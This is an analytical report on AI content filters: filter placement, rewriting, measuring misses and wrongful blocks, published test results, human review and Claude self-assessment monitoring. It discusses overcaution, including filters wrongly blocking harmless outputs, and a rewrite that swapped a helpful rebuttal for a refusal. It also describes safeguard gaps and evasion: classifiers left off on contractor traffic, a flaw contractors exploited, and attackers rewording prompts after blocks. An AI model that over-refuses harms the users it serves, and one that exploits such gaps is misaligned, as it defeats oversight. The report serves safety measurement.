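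A lenient ceiling causes a different problem. If it is above 3.68%, running no filter also qualifies, and its usefulness of 94.00% is higher than that of all three filter placements. The researchers treat the unfiltered system as a reference point and do not recommend it, but the rule does not exclude it.

The study takes the ceiling as given. Exposure alone cannot justify a ceiling, because it does not account for how severe the harm is. Because of sampling error, the 30 harmful responses shown under response filtering are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1.69% to 3.41%, so an operator with a ceiling of 2.5% could not be confident of staying under it. About half the requests in the test were harmful, so an operator would also have to measure exposure on its own traffic before applying the rule.

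### Rewriting flagged responses

Blocking a response discards all of it, including any part that was safe. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a form of response filtering that rewrites flagged responses. Probes, which are small classifiers that run on a language model's activations, first sort the request by intent and subject. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then writes either a safe version of the answer or a refusal that addresses the request. The same filter checks the new text once, and if the filter flags it again, the system blocks the exchange.

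The system sent 37 of the 120 flagged responses to be made safe and 83 to be replaced with a refusal. The filter passed 117 of the new texts, and annotators judged all 117 safe and relevant, which raised usefulness from 85.68% to 95.04%. At ceilings of 2.40% or higher, rewriting therefore beat every other option in the test, including using no filter.

The same 30 harmful responses were still shown because the filter had never flagged them for rewriting. Rewriting only flagged responses cannot lower exposure below what the response filter achieves alone, and it can raise exposure if a harmful rewrite is shown. Across the 11 versions the team tried, an automated grader measured exposure of 2.40% to 2.56%, or at most two extra harmful responses.

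Much of the gain in usefulness came from politer refusals. At least 80 of the 117 new texts were refusals, which count as useful, while a block notice does not. In one case, a user claimed that Hindus were less successful because they lacked intelligence. The model's original response rebutted the claim and explained how education and discrimination affect success. The filter flagged it anyway, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited a policy against stereotypes. Both texts got the top score for relevance.

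Some rewrites also lost information that could matter in an emergency. The team reviewed 109 rewritten outputs and found self-harm cases where the rewrite left out a crisis hotline or other source of help that the original response had given. The surviving records do not show how often this happened.

This probably happens because rewriting makes text more general to get it past the filter. A response that directly discusses suicide and includes where to find help can contain words that trigger a flag. The refusals were also short, averaging 61 words compared with 326 for the originals. In a public version of the system, the team tuned the rewriting instructions with a score that weighted passing the filter at 0.6, relevance at 0.3 and harmlessness at 0.1. The score did not specifically reward keeping a hotline number. Hu and colleagues recommend special safeguards for sensitive subjects,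 and an obvious one would be to keep crisis information in every rewrite.

### Public data and real traffic

The researchers repeated the comparison on ToxicChat, a public collection of requests to chatbots. They generated new responses to 5,654 requests with GPT-5, used a different filter, and had language models do the grading. The placements came out in the same order:

| Filter placement | Useful responses | Harmful exposure |
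|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Request only | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Response only | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Both | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Response, with rewriting | 95.99% | 0.62% |

With these data, the best filter-only placement changes at ceilings on remaining harm of 0.62% and 0.28%, and no such placement meets a ceiling below 0.19%. The filter's developers had trained it on about half of these requests, but the placements ranked in the same order when the team left those requests out.

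The team also replayed two days of real traffic, totaling 150,454 requests. Switching from filtering both requests and responses to filtering only responses cut blocked exchanges from about 224 to 172 and raised the number of harmful responses shown from about 118 to 120. On ordinary traffic, the request filter therefore added about 26 blocks for each harmful response it prevented. Privacy rules barred people from reading the conversations, so these counts depend on an automated grader whose accuracy nobody checked on this material. The replay also lacked relevance ratings, so it cannot show how usefulness changed.

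Hu and colleagues warn against treating response filtering as a general rule. Their main test used invented requests in English, each with a single response. The ranking of filter placements could change in other languages, in long conversations, or with a model that refuses less reliably. The last of these seems especially important, because response filtering did well largely thanks to the models' own refusals. A poorly trained model would send far more harmful responses to a filter that missed two-thirds of such responses.

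### Delay and withdrawn text

Microsoft's *Performance and latency* says that filtering slows responses, and suggests that switching it off might be worth considering for some lower-risk applications. The delay depends heavily on the setup. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, a call to Microsoft's filter took between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds on average, mostly because of the network. The small filter in the public test ran on local hardware and took about a hundredth of a second per text when processing them in batches. Rewriting added an average of 0.47 seconds to each flagged response in the fastest version, and 13.8 seconds when language models did the sorting instead of probes. The researchers did not measure users' total wait.

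A request filter can run while the model starts work, which hides some of the filter's delay. With a response filter, the operator must choose between making the user wait and showing unchecked text. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default setting that holds the response until every check finishes, and a faster one that shows text immediately but may briefly expose the user to harmful content. Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a compromise, in which the filter by default holds back each chunk of text until it has scanned it. In a faster mode, users see chunks immediately, and the filter blocks later chunks only after it has found something harmful.

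Microsoft has a similar fast mode and promises in *Content streaming* that a signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The developer's application then has to remove what it has already displayed. The median response in the main test by Hu and colleagues was 988 characters long, so a typical response could be fully displayed before the signal arrived. Removing it then would not help if the user had already read or copied it.

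An operator also needs a plan for when the filter fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the response goes out unfiltered, with an error note that the developer has to look for. This keeps the service running, but during an outage, users' exposure to harmful content could rise towards the unfiltered rate.

### Warnings and substitute models

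An operator can respond differently to different types of flag. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier that reports a category and a confidence level with each flag. An application could use these to block clear cyber abuse automatically and send doubtful cases of regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. For models, Microsoft lets developers either block flagged text or only label it, and a developer could use the label to add a warning.

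Some measures target the user's later behaviour. If a business repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off access. It may first hold back responses to an individual under suspicion while it runs extra checks. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

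When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to a Claude Fable model as risky in biology or cybersecurity, a less capable Opus model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the filters as intentionally broad and advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable. In a separate post about its biology filter, Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release.

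Average scores can hide how much such filters reduce a model's usefulness to some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests of Claude Fable 5 by the evaluation company Vals AI. Counting refused questions as failures, instead of passing them to the substitute model, lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But scores fell steeply in the fields that the filters cover, including graduate-level science. A toxicologist might therefore find the model close to useless, even though most users would hardly notice the filters.

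Anthropic at first hid its handling of flagged requests about developing advanced language models. It later explained, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and began showing a notice whenever a request was flagged. Without a notice, a user has no reason to contest the flag or to seek a better answer elsewhere.

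### When a model acts through tools

A response filter can act too late when the model is working as an agent, acting through tools such as email or a payment system. If an agent deletes a customer's files and then writes a message saying so, blocking the message does not restore the files.

A request filter can also raise a flag too late. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, request checks run alongside the model by default, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used a tool by the time a check flags the request. Developers can make the agent wait for the check, which delays its start. Even if the agent waits, a harmless request can lead to a harmful action, just as harmless requests drew harmful responses in the Microsoft and Goodfire test.

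Operators therefore need to check the action itself before the tool runs. Microsoft lets developers screen an agent at four points: the user's request, the call to a tool, the tool's reply and the final output. The agent's settings completely replace those of the underlying model, so a developer who sets up checks only on requests and final outputs leaves tool calls unscreened.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect, and to pause for approval before sensitive steps such as cancelling an order or editing data. These checks take time and computation. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for misaligned behaviour, which uses significant computing resources. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse an action if its review times out, whereas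 Microsoft's text filter lets a response through if its check times out.

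## Measuring what gets through and what is wrongly blocked

An operator needs to know how often its filter flags harmless outputs and how often it misses harmful ones. The filter's records list every flagged item, so staff can estimate the first error by reading a sample and counting the harmless ones. They can't count misses this way, because the records don't distinguish them from the millions of other outputs that passed. Operators therefore estimate misses mainly through random sampling, stronger graders, adversarial tests and user reports, each of which has its own bias.

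### Finding misses among unflagged outputs

The most direct method is to draw unflagged outputs at random, have people judge them, and scale up the result. The estimate is unbiased if every output has the same chance of selection and the judges are right, but the method is very inefficient when harm is rare. At the hypothetical service described earlier, about 99.9 million outputs a day go unflagged, and 500 of them are harmful. Staff who read 100,000 unflagged outputs would find 0.5 harmful ones on average, and about 61% of the time they would find none. They would have to read about two million to find ten on average.

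Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes better use of staff time. Suppose 400 of the 500 misses are among the million outputs that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 50,000 of those would contain about 20 misses, and multiplying by 20 gives the correct estimate of about 400. But the other 100 misses are scattered among 98.9 million outputs that the filter scored as clearly harmless, and a sample of 50,000 from that group would probably contain none. These misses are arguably more worrying, since a very low score suggests that the classifier doesn't recognise some kind of harm, such as a new slang name for a drug.

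A stronger grader, usually a large model that is too slow to screen live traffic, can check far more outputs than people can, but it also makes mistakes. If a sample of 200,000 outputs contains one harmful output that the filter missed, a grader that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful will mark about 200 harmless ones. Unless people check the marked outputs, the estimate of what the filter missed will be about 200 times too high. The estimate will be too low if the grader and the filter miss the same kinds of harmful output, because those outputs are counted as safe. This seems most likely when one company builds both from the same policy and similar data.

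Harmful outputs are rare, so adversarial testers write requests designed to produce them and count how many the filter catches. This shows how well the filter handles difficult material, but not how often such material appears in ordinary use. The results also depend on the testers' skill, and a fixed set of test requests becomes less informative as developers correct the failures it has exposed.

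User reports cost little to collect and can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but they are close to useless for counting the harmful outputs that a filter misses. Someone who asked for a harmful answer and got it has no reason to complain, and the person shown in a fake sexual image may never learn that it exists. News coverage or a more prominent report button can also increase the number of reports without any change in the outputs.

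When a service's outputs are public, outsiders can sample them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, estimated from a sample that the chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Both numbers depend on what the Center counted as sexualised, which is a broader category than illegal. The number for children is also proportionally less certain, because children appeared in fewer than 1 in 100 of the sexualised images. Nobody outside the company could make a similar estimate for private conversations.

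### The ChatGPT Images 2.0 results

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports an adversarial test scored by a stronger grader, in enough detail to separate the image model's failures from those of the filters. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has two main layers of protection. Classifiers check the text of a request before the image model runs, and a separate model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies checks the finished image before the user sees it.

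OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce images that break its policies. In standard mode, each prompt produced one image. Thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it draws, produced so few bad images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more, for a total of 6,944. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image broke policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the bad images each layer would have caught.

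| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Bad images that the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Bad images that the request check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Bad images that either check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Bad images that escaped both checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
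| Safe results, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Judged by recall, thinking mode looks much worse. Its filters missed one bad image in eight, against one in 25 in standard mode. Yet the share of safe results hardly differs, because harmful exposure is the share of images that break policy multiplied by the miss rate:

standard mode: (685 ÷ 3,112) × (27 ÷ 685) = 27 ÷ 3,112 = 0.87%

thinking mode: (464 ÷ 6,944) × (58 ÷ 464) = 58 ÷ 6,944 = 0.84%

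Thinking mode made bad images less than a third as often, but its filters missed them about three times as often, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a safe image where it can, which explains why it made fewer bad images and probably also why the filters' recall was lower. If the model makes safe images from the most blatant requests, the bad images that remain come disproportionately from requests whose harm is harder to spot. The request check's recall fell by 29 percentage points and the image check's by only 10, which fits this explanation.

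The difference in recall is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in exposure is well within sampling error, since 27 failures in 3,112 images are consistent with a true rate of about 0.6% to 1.3%. An operator that compared the two modes by recall would therefore reject thinking mode without good reason. Looking only at exposure, however, would hide how much thinking mode relies on the image model itself to avoid producing harmful images. If a later update made the model produce more of them, these filters would catch a smaller share than the standard-mode figure of 96.1% suggests.

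The two checks came close to failing independently. If they had done so in standard mode, both would have missed 12.7% × 22.8%, or 2.9%, of the bad images, for a combined recall of 97.1%. The actual recall was 96.1%, with 27 misses instead of about 20. In thinking mode, independence would give a combined recall of 88.0%, and the actual figure was 87.5%, with 58 misses instead of about 56. In standard mode, an image that got past one check was somewhat more likely to get past the other, but part of that may be chance because it amounts to only seven extra images.

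All of these figures depend on the grader's verdicts being correct. In standard mode, the grader judged 2,427 images harmless. If 1% of them broke policy and the filters also let them through, there would be 24 more misses, almost doubling the total and lowering recall to 92.8%. Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes random errors but can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

The figures are not everyday rates either, as OpenAI stresses. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports an output of 4 billion images a week. Hardly anyone's requests resemble the test prompts, so it would be meaningless to apply the 0.87% to all 4 billion, which would give almost 35 million bad images a week. If 1 request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, about 3,500 bad images a week would get through, and if 1 in 1,000 did, about 35,000. OpenAI would need to know the real share to estimate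 exposure from its test result.

The results also do not show how bad the 27 and 58 images were. OpenAI treats biological weapons separately because, in a few cases, an expert found images accurate enough that they might help a novice make a dangerous substance. This may be the most severe harm in the test, but its published results are the least detailed. OpenAI tested its image check on 772 images of this kind and reported only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters.

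### How the later test differs

OpenAI has since replaced the product twice, with Images 2.5 in September (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and Images 2.6, whose system card is listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, in November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports whether each prompt ended in a safe image, a block or an unsafe image that reached the user, instead of the recall of each layer. Unsafe images made up 1.09% of outcomes for one version of the model, Sunburst, and 1.41% for another, Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

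That is nearly twice the 0.87% or 0.84% that Images 2.0 scored in April. The new prompts were probably harder, or the grading stricter, since the product is unlikely to have become twice as dangerous in five months. Adversarial results can only be compared within one test. Even within the September test, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the three systems in the share of unsafe images shown, so the apparent improvement over Images 2.0 may be due to chance.

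The results by category vary much more. These are some of them for Sunburst:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
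| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The model rarely produced a safe image from sexual prompts, so nearly all the protection came from the filters. Assuming every blocked prompt would have led to an unsafe image, the filters caught 99.4% of unsafe sexual images but only about 78% of unsafe images about wrongdoing. This may be partly because nudity is visible in the image, while a picture of a document or a tool may be harmful only because of what someone intends to do with it. An operator that reported only the 1.09% average would hide this difference.

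### Zero failures and repeated attempts

The 0.00% for extremism does not mean that the system never shows extremist images. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials produce no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The percentages in the extremism row would fit a category of just 39 prompts. If there were only 39, the true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as about 7.5%, far above the average for all categories.

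The same rule shows how much testing is needed to establish a very low rate. An operator that finds no harmful images in a random sample of 10,000 can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At 4 billion images a week, that could still mean up to 1.2 million harmful ones. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would need to find no harmful images in a random sample of about 3 million, using a grader reliable enough to detect them.

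A low failure rate per attempt also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the 0.87% rate in OpenAI's standard-mode test, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9913^100, or about 58%. The chance is about 8% for 10 attempts and almost 99% for 500.

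Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If 0.87% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, someone who submitted the same randomly chosen prompt 100 times would still have only a 0.87% chance of success. A person who learns from each refusal, however, could do better than 58%. The operator can also end the series early by suspending the account, as OpenAI sometimes does when it detects a pattern of attempts to misuse its image models for biology. Someone who wants a single fake image of a classmate needs only one success, whereas a weapon would require reliable answers to many questions. A rate of 0.87% might therefore be tolerable for one harm and far too high for another.

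### Traffic that bypasses the filter

Tests measure how well a classifier works when it is running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on part of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap covered the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026. In that time, roughly 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, generated about 133 million exchanges.

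The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no reviewer received a signal that anything was wrong. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking to misuse the models could probably have got a job at one of them.

A gap like this lowers the recall of the whole system even if the classifier is excellent. If a classifier catches 95% of the harmful outputs it screens, but one harmful output in ten bypasses it, the system catches only 85.5%. Measuring the classifier more carefully would not reveal the problem. Anthropic tested its production classifiers on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during the eleven months, but a result for screened traffic does not measure harm in unscreened traffic. The company's February 2026 risk report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source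 of risk.

Anthropic used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

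This is fairly reassuring about the 62, which staff read in full. The sample of 30 is weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, up to a tenth of the roughly 380 safety-testing conversations could have been concerning without any appearing in it. Reading flagged conversations also cannot show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other unknown gaps are now more likely.

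A search of old records may well miss some incidents. In a separate investigation in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents that affected outside parties. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the missed records while preparing material for an outside evaluator, found a fourth incident among them, and then widened the search to about 481 million records.

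Reports from outsiders are a weak way to count errors, but they can expose gaps that internal measurement misses. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that one of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. An operator could look for such gaps sooner by regularly sending known test items along every route to its models and checking that each item is flagged.

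### Auditing wrongful blocks

Wrongful blocks are much easier to count than misses, because they are all among the outputs the filter flags. At the hypothetical service, the filter flags 109,490 outputs a day. Suppose staff read a random 1,000 of these and judge 913 harmless. Scaling up gives about 100,000 wrongful blocks a day, with a margin of error of about 2%. Staff could read 100,000 unflagged outputs and probably still learn nothing about the number of misses.

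A company can truthfully report this result as 91.3% of flags being wrong or as 0.1% of harmless outputs being flagged, and the second sounds far better. Anthropic gave neither figure for Constitutional Classifiers++. It reported only the share of all traffic that was flagged, and the share wrongly blocked can be no higher than that.

Blocked requests are harder to audit than blocked outputs, because there is no answer to judge. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in the Microsoft and Goodfire study by generating an answer to every request with the filters off. An operator can do the same on a sample of its own blocked requests, though it would have to keep the answers on the most dangerous subjects secure.

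Complaints and appeals are as unreliable for measuring wrongful blocks as user reports are for measuring misses. Many people rephrase the request or go elsewhere instead of complaining. Others stop asking about a subject once they expect a refusal, and the filter has no record of the questions they never asked. Test sets of harmless requests that look harmful avoid this problem, but they tend to exaggerate the error rate because ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases.

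OpenAI's Images 2.0 card gives no figure for wrongful blocks. Its measure of safe results counts an image as safe if it was harmless or if the filters caught it, so a filter that blocked every image would score 100%. The Images 2.5 card reports safe images and blocks separately, so a filter that blocked everything would show no safe images. But its column for blocked unsafe images includes every test prompt that the filters blocked, whether or not the image would have been harmful. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 21.9% of prompts blocked for Sunburst would have led to an acceptable image.

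The share of outcomes that were safe images rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and these differences were statistically significant. More people who type a risky prompt may therefore get a usable picture instead of a block. Measuring wrongful blocks properly would require a second test that uses ordinary requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a medical diagram or a war scene.

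An audit's results also depend on the policy it applies, so people who disagree about what should be blocked will get different error rates from the same data. OpenAI's list of material to guard against in the Images 2.5 test includes religious satire. If the filter blocks a cartoon mocking a bishop, an auditor who follows that list will record a correct block, while many people would call it censorship. The auditor's error rate measures how faithfully the filter applies the company's rules, not whether those rules forbid the right things.

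### Unequal errors across groups and languages

A filter's average error rate can be low even when its error rate is high for some people. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Susan Hao and colleagues, 2023) offers an early framework for this problem. It separates safety and fairness in image generation from what it calls metric equity, which concerns whether measurements work equally well for different groups. A filter could block nearly all harmful images and still fail on metric equity because its mistakes fall mostly on one group.

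The clearest recent figures concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier that estimates whether a previously unknown image is CSAM, and a model card documenting its performance. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the evaluation.

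The gap looks even wider when expressed as misses. The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of those in the other groups, so it was about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged Black. Overall recall can hide such a gap. If 1 in 10 images in a test belonged to a group with recall of 61% and the rest to groups with recall of 88%, overall recall would still be about 85%.

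Rodriguez and colleagues warn that the effect on children depends on whether the test images resemble those that investigators and companies encounter. They add that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which makes it harder to tell what the classifier gets wrong. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so nobody can say whether OpenAI's is better or worse. Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. They expect other classifiers to have similar gaps, since researchers have documented unequal errors in text moderation and image filtering for years. Criticising only the company that disclosed a gap would discourage others from looking for their own.

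OpenAI could catch more of the missed images by lowering the threshold for everyone, but that would also flag more innocent family photographs. Better training data for the group with low recall might avoid that tradeoff, but developers depend on a few organisations for access to it. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a challenge for the whole field.

A filter can also wrongly block content about some groups more often than others, and recall doesn't measure this. Suppose a nudity filter screens 10,000 harmless beach photographs of women and flags 300, then screens 10,000 of men and flags 60. It would be wrongly blocking photographs of women five times as often. For text, an auditor can take harmless sentence templates, like those OpenAI added to its early classifier's training data, change only the group mentioned, and compare the scores. Templates are easy to produce, but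 they don't capture how people write about themselves, as in the sentence about coming out that two models flagged in Hu's test.

Operators need to measure each language separately for the same reason. If English accounts for 95% of harmful outputs, and the filter catches 97% of those but only half of those in other languages, overall recall is still almost 95%. Random sampling will not reveal the gap quickly. A language with 1% of the traffic would contribute about 1,000 outputs to a random sample of 100,000, and finding no harm among them would not rule out a harm rate of up to 0.3%. The operator has to sample each language deliberately and pay people who speak it to judge the results. Translating an English test set is cheaper, but it leaves out local slurs, euphemisms and political references, which a classifier trained mostly on English is especially likely to miss.

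## What human reviewers do

Automated classifiers do most of the screening. People label the examples that the classifiers learn from, read what the classifiers flag, decide what happens to accounts, refer some cases to police or child-protection bodies, and audit the classifiers. Companies tend to call all of this "human review", although the jobs give reviewers different powers and access to different information about users.

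### The five jobs

Labels on training examples affect people's accounts only through the classifier that learns from them. But if several labellers share a misunderstanding, the classifier can make thousands of wrong decisions a day.

Some companies also pay people to rate ordinary chats, a practice easily confused with moderation. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the chatbot's replies, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic told the same outlet that it also uses human review to improve its models. Because the aim is to improve answers, reviewers can read conversations from users who have broken no rules.

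According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or decide that the user broke the rules or may carry out an act of violence. The context often settles the decision. For example, a question about how long a body takes to decompose is probably harmless if it follows twenty messages about the plot of a crime novel.

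Staff who decide on accounts have more power over users. When OpenAI finds an offence that deserves a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI also uses lighter penalties, and in November 2026 it added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find CSAM. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a warning explains the consequences and points to specialist help, while OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

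Companies refer some cases to outside organizations. OpenAI first investigates the more serious cases in depth, using structured criteria to judge the level of risk, and notifies police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In the United States, reports of CSAM go instead to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs a national reporting hub.

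Reviewers' last job is to audit the automated systems. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* explains that staff queue some cases for human review for this purpose, and that people decide edge cases.

Reviewers who work from flags see only what the system is set to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were at one time looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. More reviewers would not have helped, because those conversations were not in their queue.

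### Why people seldom check an answer first

Chatbots produce too many outputs for people to review each one before it is sent, as an editor can with newspaper articles. The hypothetical service described earlier produces 100 million outputs a day. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the service would need more than 400,000 people working eight hours a day without a break, and users would wait at least two minutes for every reply.

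The service could have people check only the flagged outputs, about 109,500 a day. At two minutes each, that takes about 3,650 hours of reading a day, or 456 reviewers working eight hours each. But reviewers don't read for all eight hours of a shift, and the service runs seven days a week. If each reviewer reads for six hours per shift and works five shifts a week, the service would need to employ about 850.

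A large company could afford that, but only 8.7% of the flags are correct at the example's base rate, so the equivalent of 416 of the 456 reviewers would spend the day reading harmless text. Two minutes is also optimistic for a fifty-message conversation, or one in a language that few of the staff speak. At ten minutes per flag, the company would need almost 2,300 reviewers.

Delay is just as serious a problem. Flags arrive at all hours, and someone who has asked about chest pain cannot wait for a reviewer just because the answer contained a phrase that resembled drug advice. Operators therefore usually let the classifier block or pass the answer immediately and have people review some cases later, when they can still act on the account.

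Approval in advance is more practical for an agent's sensitive actions, such as sending a payment, than for answers, because there are fewer such actions. The person approving is often the user or an employee of the business running the agent, who knows what the payment is for, while a moderator at the AI company would have to guess.

### How machines rank cases for people

If a service has too few reviewers to read everything, it has to decide what they read first. Sorting flags by the classifier's score is the simplest method, but it puts obvious cases ahead of important ones. Suppose one flag has a 90% chance of being an insult and another has a 5% chance of being a real plan to attack a school. If an insult counts as 1 unit of harm and an attack as 1,000, the expected harm is 0.9 for the first flag and 50 for the second. The reviewer should read the possible attack plan first, even though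 it is probably a false alarm.

Some tools rank material for review. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends several to developers, including a Google service that classifies images and videos and assigns each a priority for review. A higher priority means the material is more likely to be abusive.

Ranking also determines which flags go unread. A reviewer who takes two minutes per flag reads 240 in eight hours, so 100 reviewers at the hypothetical service would read 24,000 flags a day and leave about 85,500 unread. If the ranking consistently puts one kind of danger near the bottom, no reviewer will discover the mistake. The operator can guard against this by having staff read a small random sample of the low-ranked flags.

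Anthropic has built a ranking method into Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how high a priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation, and the user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment.

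The method needs little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation. A language model keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, which avoids reprocessing everything for each new word. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that the extra computation is less than 2%, as measured on real traffic.

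On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not reflect harm that both miss. The two may share blind spots, because Anthropic trained Claude for the task on example assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it partly for matching that model's priorities.

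There is some evidence that the method works beyond its training examples. 凤凰网 reports that when the researchers removed all examples of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. More capable models also did better. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate.

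A rate of 1% would still be too high for people to read every flag. At that rate, self-assessment at the hypothetical service would flag about 7,800 harmful outputs and just under a million harmless ones a day, enough work for about 4,200 reviewers. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and passes accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

Grouping helps because repeated flags are much stronger evidence than single ones. If false flags were independent, a harmless user with ten conversations in a day would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one, but only about a 1 in 40 million chance of five or more. In practice they are not independent, because a crime novelist or a security tester will set off the same false flag repeatedly. A business with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would also get about 1,000 false flags by chance,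 so the safety team has to compare the number of flags with the amount of traffic. For authorised security testing, administrators can list approved targets in the instruction, and Claude then lets work on those targets pass while still flagging attacks on others.

Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block answers. When the researchers tried it, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker immediately learns that something triggered the filter and can try a different wording. A flag that the user never sees avoids giving this feedback, but the harmful answer has already reached the user.

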